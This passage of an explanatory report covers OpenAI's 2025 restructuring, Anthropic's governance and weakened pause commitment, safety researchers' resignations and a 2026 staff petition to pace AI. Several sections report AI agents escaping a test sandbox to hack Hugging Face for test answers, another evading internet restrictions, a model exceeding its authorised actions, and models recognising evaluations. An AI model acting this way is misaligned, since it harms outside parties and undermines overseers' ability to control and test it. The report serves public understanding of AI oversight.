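| $3 trillion | $2,020 billion | $780 billion |

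On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off under the new terms until profits reach about $1.3 trillion. Above that it is worse off, and the caps were meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual threshold because OpenAI has not published the caps. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

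### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta each set conditions for not objecting. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises hers, and California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives Bonta's in full. The main ones were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
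- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's stated mission and any sale of the company.
- California's attorney general receives at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a change of mission, and can hire experts at its expense to review major transactions.
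- Senior managers make themselves available to his office every quarter, and the company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

The nonprofit's control has some weak points. It depends on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board may choose to give up. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Because the nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the shares, removing directors without its support would take about 90 per cent of the other shares, but that figure would fall if new share issues diluted its stake.

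### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

Under both agreements, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It also oversees the company's safety and security processes for developing and deploying models. California's agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. That wording suggests the committee could block a training run as well as a product launch, but the agreement does not state this. The committee's detailed powers are in a September 2024 board document that Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish.

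Most of these powers already existed. California's agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The attorneys general kept the committee inside the nonprofit, which would have had no say over safety under the December plan, and secured advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In October 2025 he was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on that board, so the committee's other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, served on both. The agreements required the nonprofit to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year, but that director did not have to join the committee. Directors who serve on both boards must take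 yearly training on their different duties. When they vote on the committee, they may consider only the mission, but at other meetings they are responsible for the company's commercial success.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to impose its judgement in 2023, but its defeat supports his doubt that such control can last.

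In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power to stop a release, and no such case was public. The agreements do not require OpenAI to announce the committee's interventions, and outsiders could mistake a model the committee had delayed for one that was simply late. The lack of an announcement therefore does not show whether the committee has used its powers.

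### What the opponents won

The open letter ended with six safeguards that its signatories wanted OpenAI to keep. OpenAI kept one in weaker form and parts of three others.

| Safeguard sought in April 2025 | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leaders owe a legal duty to the mission | The nonprofit's directors do; the company's directors must put it first only on safety and security |
| Profit and winning the race come second to the mission | Only on safety and security |
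| Attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce the duty | Attorneys general can enforce it against the nonprofit and can enforce their own conditions |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Lost |
| OpenAI stops competing and helps a safer project that is close to AGI | The company adopts the charter containing this promise, but its certificate of incorporation leaves it out |
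| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost; Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI |

The safety exception may be narrow. A company can weaken safety by lobbying against certain laws, but Not For Private Gain points out that the requirement to put the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying decisions. Even so, the coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

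The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for the May reversal. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the brief and the letter, and later hired a financial adviser to analyse the deal. Her office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI likewise cited talks with both offices, as well as with civic leaders. Unlike the former employees, the attorneys general could have sued to block the deal. The reversal also came only 12 days after the open letter, so the letter is unlikely to have started the change of course.

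Musk's lawsuit added pressure by leaving investors unsure whether a court would undo the conversion. But the judge had refused in March 2025 to block it while the case continued, and the jury rejected the suit a year after the reversal. The former employees' contribution is harder to measure. They gave the attorneys general a detailed argument that the nonprofit should keep control as well as money, and first-hand evidence that OpenAI had cited that control to recruit people. Several of the final conditions resemble what they asked for, though neither office has said publicly that their evidence changed its terms.

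## Anthropic's staff, its trust and the change to its pause commitment

Some of the former employees who fought OpenAI's restructuring had by then moved to Anthropic, which earlier dissenters from OpenAI had founded. Anthropic recruits people for its safety mission, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of its directors. The company nevertheless withdrew its best-known safety commitment in February 2026, a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

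### A company founded by leaving

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with six colleagues around the turn of 2021 over disagreements about AI safety, as Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) recounts. The seven founded Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Amodei had written most of the charter that set out OpenAI's promises, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

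Anthropic later made it easier for others to leave OpenAI. Jan Leike and John Schulman could resign without giving up their research because Anthropic wanted them to continue it. Anthropic's own staff lack a similar alternative. Many joined because they thought Anthropic was the most careful frontier lab, so those who stop trusting it may have to leave the industry.

Recruiting for a mission brings in more people who will notice and care about a broken safety promise. It also brings in people who trust the leaders, because the founders gave up senior jobs over safety. That trust, which Hirschman called loyalty, can delay protest for a long time. The mission also gives people a reason to stay after a disappointment: if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, careful people should be among the builders.

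### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. The trustees, of whom there should be five according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, elect their own successors. Anthropic picked the first ones.
2. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.
3. The board oversees the chief executive and can dismiss him.

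The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it does not run the company day to day. To stop a dangerous release, trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

This indirectness reassured investors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, Time reported. But a structure that protects investors from a sudden dismissal also slows trustees in acting on a safety problem.

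The trust is also limited by its trustees' expertise. One of the first trustees, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, left in 2024 for a government post. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experienced outsiders can still ask managers hard questions, but they will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them which questions matter.

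Investors' rights also limited the trust's power. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a failsafe in case the trust went wrong, but investors could have used it to weaken a trust that was working as intended.

For its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic rearranged the votes among five classes of share.

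| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon; Anthropic's charitable fund | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
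| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can determine the outcome of a general shareholder vote, including elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose. By Financial Express' figures, each founder has another 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, so the seven have about 61 per cent if they vote together. Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

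The Class E shares give Anthropic's staff votes reserved for employees, which staff at Google and OpenAI lack. According to Zvi, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The votes may therefore help the founders more than dissenters. Founders in a dispute with the trustees would need the staff's support, which gives employees some bargaining power, but the votes would do little for a safety researcher in a dispute with the founders.

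The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee.

### The promise to pause, before and after

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set stronger safeguards at each higher level. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". In May 2025 the company applied the third level's safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

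The first version of the pause commitment allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic admitted the risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

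Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Matter | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Hold back the model and stop training more capable ones | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | A possible reason for an exception | Part of the ordinary test |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements that Anthropic sets for itself | Some steps it will take alone, and recommendations for the whole industry |
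| Plans | Required safeguards at each level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that do not bind the company |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |

Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the protections need four more months of work. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had to wait unless it invoked an exception. Under version 3.0, its leaders first consider how far ahead they are, and if a rival is two months behind, the policy no longer obliges them to wait.

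Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. One company probably could not achieve some of the safeguards for the highest levels, such as protection against theft by the best-equipped states. Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

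This argument is plausible, but every other lab could make it too. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead is weakest when competition is most intense, which is when staff have most reason to fear that managers will cut corners. The promise may also rarely apply. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Zvi put the best new models from OpenAI and Google only three and four points behind Anthropic's on a widely used index of model quality. The policy does not define a significant lead numerically, but few people would consider those gaps significant.

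Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, read a draft of the new policy. He told Time he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and no single moment causes alarm. The old thresholds were crude, but they gave employees a clear point at which to object.

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow its most advanced work. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the lab) but will not slow down alone. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), which is the work that most worries its critics.

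Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about how it divides its computing power. It disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent, but that was a share of a different total, and OpenAI never showed that it had kept the promise.

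### Who approved the change, and what staff said

Under the policy, any change needed approval from Anthropic's board, which had to consult the trust first. The trustees could advise against version 3.0 but could not veto it. They could have replaced directors who ignored their advice, but that would have been a drastic response to a change in a policy's wording. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resisted the change, welcomed it or helped to shape it.

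The most detailed public comment from an employee was a personal post by Holden Karnofsky defending the new version of the policy, published the day it took effect. Karnofsky worked on the new version and is married to Daniela Amodei. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, and he accepted significant responsibility for the change. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. That is correct, but many people outside the company, and probably some inside it, had understood the promise as binding.

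No staff petition against the change became public. Employees may have agreed with it or trusted the people who made it. The timing may also have helped management. That same week, the Pentagon was threatening to punish Anthropic over its limits on military use, and the chief executive was risking government business to keep them. This gave staff good reason to rally behind their leaders and made it difficult to attack him for weakening a different commitment.

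### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He had worked on models' tendency to flatter users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covered a week in which researchers responsible for safety guardrails publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic.

In an open letter to his colleagues, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He said he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry.

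In the letter, Sharma did not name a decision he opposed or mention the policy. Version 3.0 took effect fifteen days later, but the timing alone does not show a connection.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was much more direct. A 27-year-old British mathematician, he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from text and images. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety job at Anthropic, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the AI race. Before leaving, he consulted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI two years earlier. Kokotajlo told him he was right to go.

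He resigned on 8 September in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. The first post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.

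In the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports in Turkish, Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. His criticism applies to the reasoning behind version 3.0, whether or not he had that policy in mind.

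Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon had called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors and that his concern was about the future. He also said that models now routinely recognise when people are testing them. Anthropic's prospectus supports this claim, describing such awareness as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

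Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought the company was doing what it could, but said it had no plan so far for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise very capable models, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The article also reports Hubinger's caveat that current models pose a relatively low risk.

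Both men agreed with Coxon's description of the danger, but neither said Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to denying it. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, resigned within two days of Coxon. Until then, very few people had left the company over AI risk.

Amodei's essay, which appeared four days after the resignation, was the closest thing to a response from Anthropic's leadership, though Coxon may not have prompted it. Coxon seemed to find such statements sincere. The next day he told NBC News that the people who run the labs would like to slow down, and suggested that Congress let them regulate themselves while it worked on something more lasting.

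He sounded harsher on 5 October, when he testified to the New York City Council. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path, and that he called the companies "extremely reckless". He told the council that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that development of the most advanced AI had to slow down. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, represented the company by video. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to send people after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them.

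Coxon left Anthropic with no equity in the company because he had stayed four months and none vests before six. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, which people who warn that AI is dangerously powerful are often accused of doing. He still held equity in OpenAI. Zvi noted that Coxon had pledged in November to donate his equity, presumably meaning the OpenAI holding, since he had no other equity from the labs.

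### Whether open criticism changes anything

There is a good case that these events reflect well on Anthropic. Ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public, Hubinger said publicly that it lacked a plan for its central problem, even though he and his colleagues presumably had a great deal of money at stake. Former staff can speak as well. In 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit terms became public, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Researchers sometimes affect decisions too. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that they complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

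But tolerating this kind of criticism did the company little harm. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", so Hubinger's fears did not contradict what it told investors. Buyers still paid more for the shares than the price range Anthropic first proposed. An employee who publicly accused named managers of hiding a failed safety test would be much harder to tolerate, but neither Coxon nor his supporters made that kind of accusation.

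Zvi doubts that staff are as free to speak as they seem. He writes that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current employees from discussing existential risk, especially at Anthropic. If so, the people who spoke up for Coxon may have been those senior enough to ignore the pressure.

The criticism has not visibly changed the policy, which still includes the condition about a significant lead. Anthropic still refuses to slow down unless others do. Its critics and leaders largely agree about the danger, so their discussions are friendly, but critics have less to expose. They disagree about whether a careful company should keep racing. Staff have so far been able to speak about this, but have had less power to decide it.

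### What the listing changes

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed a confidential draft prospectus. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

Existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An employee with 50,000 vested shares held about $4.4 million in stock on 23 November but may have had little cash. The founders face restrictions of up to a year on the shares they kept, but under the prospectus each was to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth about $280 million at the offer price.

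The listing gives staff a reason to stay and keep the share price up until spring, but makes leaving much easier after that. OpenAI could threaten to exclude former employees from the private share sales that turned their units into cash, but a listed company can't use that threat against people who can sell vested shares on the open market. Resignations will also become harder to interpret, because someone who quits in 2027 may be worried, rich or both, whereas Coxon plainly gave up money to leave.

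About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. Canelakes cites an estimate that the pledges, the matching shares and the company's own charitable fund were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. At that size, each extra dollar on the share price adds roughly $1.6 billion. An employee who has pledged most of her wealth still has a motive to protect Anthropic's value, because funding for the causes she cares about depends on it. If those causes include AI safety research, some of Anthropic's outside critics will have the same motive.

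The directors now answer to public shareholders, who have little say. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. It also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a further warning: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

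Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets shareholders who own 2 per cent of such a company sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. At Anthropic, 2 per cent would be worth about $30 billion. For a listed company, however, shares worth $2 million are enough, and several people can combine their holdings. A few Anthropic employees could therefore sue with about 23,000 shares between them. They would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. Investors who thought the company too cautious could sue under the same rule.

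Anthropic's bills may be a bigger obstacle to a pause than its shareholders are. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to survive a pause without raising more from investors. But it had also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Zvi. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. A pause in training would not reduce those payments, and if Anthropic also lost customers because of it, the company could soon struggle to pay.

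The founders' control ends once most of them have left. Their Class F share then lapses, and the trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. The employees' Class E shares lapse at the same time, leaving staff with only the votes attached to any ordinary shares they still own.

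## The 2026 staff petition to slow AI development

In a public letter, Jacob Coxon and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies asked the American government to help create the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Coxon resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately, whereas Google's staff had mostly failed when they petitioned their own managers.

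### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped the sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently because it might hold solutions to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed what its models had done.

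Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the security breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally" and had forced OpenAI to pause training. The breach probably brought in signatures, but concern was already growing. On 4 June Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and had disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

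### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a few paragraphs long and does not mention Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. They warned that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

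The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. In CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The signatories didn't specify the tools either. A workable agreement would need at least a measure of progress (such as the computing power used in a training run), a way for outsiders to check it, and a penalty for exceeding the limit. Each is difficult, and people who agree that "tools" are needed could easily disagree about all three.

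Some signatories expressed very different views in their personal comments on the letter's site. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, signed this one but hoped the resulting rules would not sprawl.

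In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi considered the wording masterful because people could sign without deciding whether to slow down now or how bad the worst outcome might be. This made signing easier, but it also meant the government could claim that almost any international discussion of AI met the request.

### Who signed

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, which is unusual for a staff petition. Employees of frontier AI companies could sign by name or anonymously, whatever their job. The signatories included chief scientists, recruiters and account executives.

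The petition had 1,134 signatures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 by early August. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a launch-day copy of the list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which allows a breakdown of the first 1,134 signatures by employer. Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reproduces, compared a slightly higher count from that evening with the companies' staff totals on LinkedIn.

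| Employer | Signatures in the saved copy | Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Other employers | 18 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| xAI | None | None | Not given | 0% |

LinkedIn totals are rough because people write their own entries and don't always update them. Google's share is probably too high for DeepMind alone, because Trask's staff total seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people elsewhere at Google, such as a security officer in its cloud business.

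About 4 per cent of staff at the three employers with the most signatories had signed by the first evening. That is close to the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter in 2018, and far below the 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff who backed Altman in 2023.

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than 4 per cent. Senior signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei signed with several of Anthropic's other founders, and was the only chief executive among the twenty names the site displayed first. SmarterX also lists Ilya Sutskever, by then chief executive of the lab Safe Superintelligence.

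Far fewer lab employees had signed a stronger appeal, the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, and no one from their leadership. The new letter probably drew more signatures both because it asked for much less and because it followed nine months of rapid progress and alarming incidents, but there is no way to tell which mattered more.

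### What the missing signatures show

The other 96 per cent were not necessarily opponents. Trask took his figures on the first evening, and the total rose by 190 over the next few days, so some people signed later. Others may never have seen the letter, thought it was a matter for researchers, or considered it too weak.

Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names. Fear of their employer is a less convincing explanation for those at OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies supported the letter. The anonymous signatories may have worried about future employers, online abuse or their immigration status. Open support had still become far more common at OpenAI since 2024, when all four then-current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. More than 200 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter by name.

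The absence of any xAI signatories is harder to interpret. The organisers may have had no contacts there, or staff may have disagreed with the petition or been afraid to sign even anonymously. Elon Musk's views don't settle the matter, because he had recently endorsed Demis Hassabis's proposal for an international body to set standards for new models.

Meta's 62 signatures are few for such a large company, but most of its employees don't work on frontier AI. Without knowing how many do, nobody can calculate a share comparable with Anthropic's. Meta declined to comment on the letter.

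### Why staff wrote to the government

Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs are equally advanced. If both take the danger seriously, they would rather slow down together than race. But each does better by continuing, whether or not the other slows down, so both race.

A petition to Altman or Amodei could have slowed only one company. A government can bind all the companies in its territory and negotiate with other governments about the rest. Negotiation matters because American labs and officials fear that China would overtake them during a pause. An agreement would also need outside inspection, since each lab would have a reason to cheat. Investors also put pressure on any lab that slows down alone. By Axios' estimate, roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

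The Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks under export controls, and had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, so labs had a commercial reason to prefer a predictable system.

The dilemma is less absolute than the signatories suggested, because OpenAI had just paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals. Staff could have asked each company to promise short pauses after serious incidents, or to publish the conditions under which it would stop. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

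The choice of addressee also explains why the companies could endorse the letter. It required nothing of them, and any eventual rule would restrict their competitors too. OpenAI agreed that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to its own research from June. Signing was hardly dissent for an Anthropic employee, since the chief executive had also signed. Some signatories later opposed their employers more directly. Coxon and Sofia Liguori of DeepMind, who both signed by name, had resigned by the end of October.

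### Amodei's essay and the autumn pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

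Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed evaluators embedded in labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. A hostile account, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), quotes his call to slow the improvement of AI models and his assurance that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

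Altman agreed within hours and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. Hassabis and Musk also supported the general direction, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position has some merit, because a company that delays an unsafe model on its own initiative doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. But this approach depends on each company recognising the danger in time, and OpenAI had not noticed its own models breaking into Hugging Face.

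On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web access. It intended to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

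### How much of this the staff caused

The labs slowed some of their work in the months after the letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that staff pressure was responsible.

| Event | Known reason | Evidence of staff pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pauses | The breach at Hugging Face | None public; Altman was already describing a pause when the letter appeared |
| Amodei's essay | Rapid progress toward AI that builds its successors | Coxon had just resigned, but Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June |
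| OpenAI's September pause | An agent that evaded internet restrictions | None public |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Staff ran the tests as part of their jobs |

OpenAI would probably have paused after the two security incidents even without the petition, because a company that has lost control of its models faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. Staff had a different kind of influence on the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Specialists tested the model and managers acted on the results, which is how a safety framework is meant to work. The specialists achieved more than OpenAI's Superalignment team did with its requests for computing power, but their success isn't evidence that protest works.

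The letter's clearest direct result was the pair of company endorsements, though even these may have taken the staff little effort, given OpenAI's part in the wording. Schulman hoped the letter would establish "common knowledge", meaning that people at each lab would know that their counterparts elsewhere were worried, and that the others knew it too. The letter surely created some common knowledge, which can make coordination easier. It may also have made it safer for executives to talk about slowing down. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had overwhelmingly sided with Altman, the chief executive, against a more cautious board, but by August 2026 he could see hundreds of his employees, including his chief scientist, asking for a way to slow down. We can only guess whether this changed what he said.

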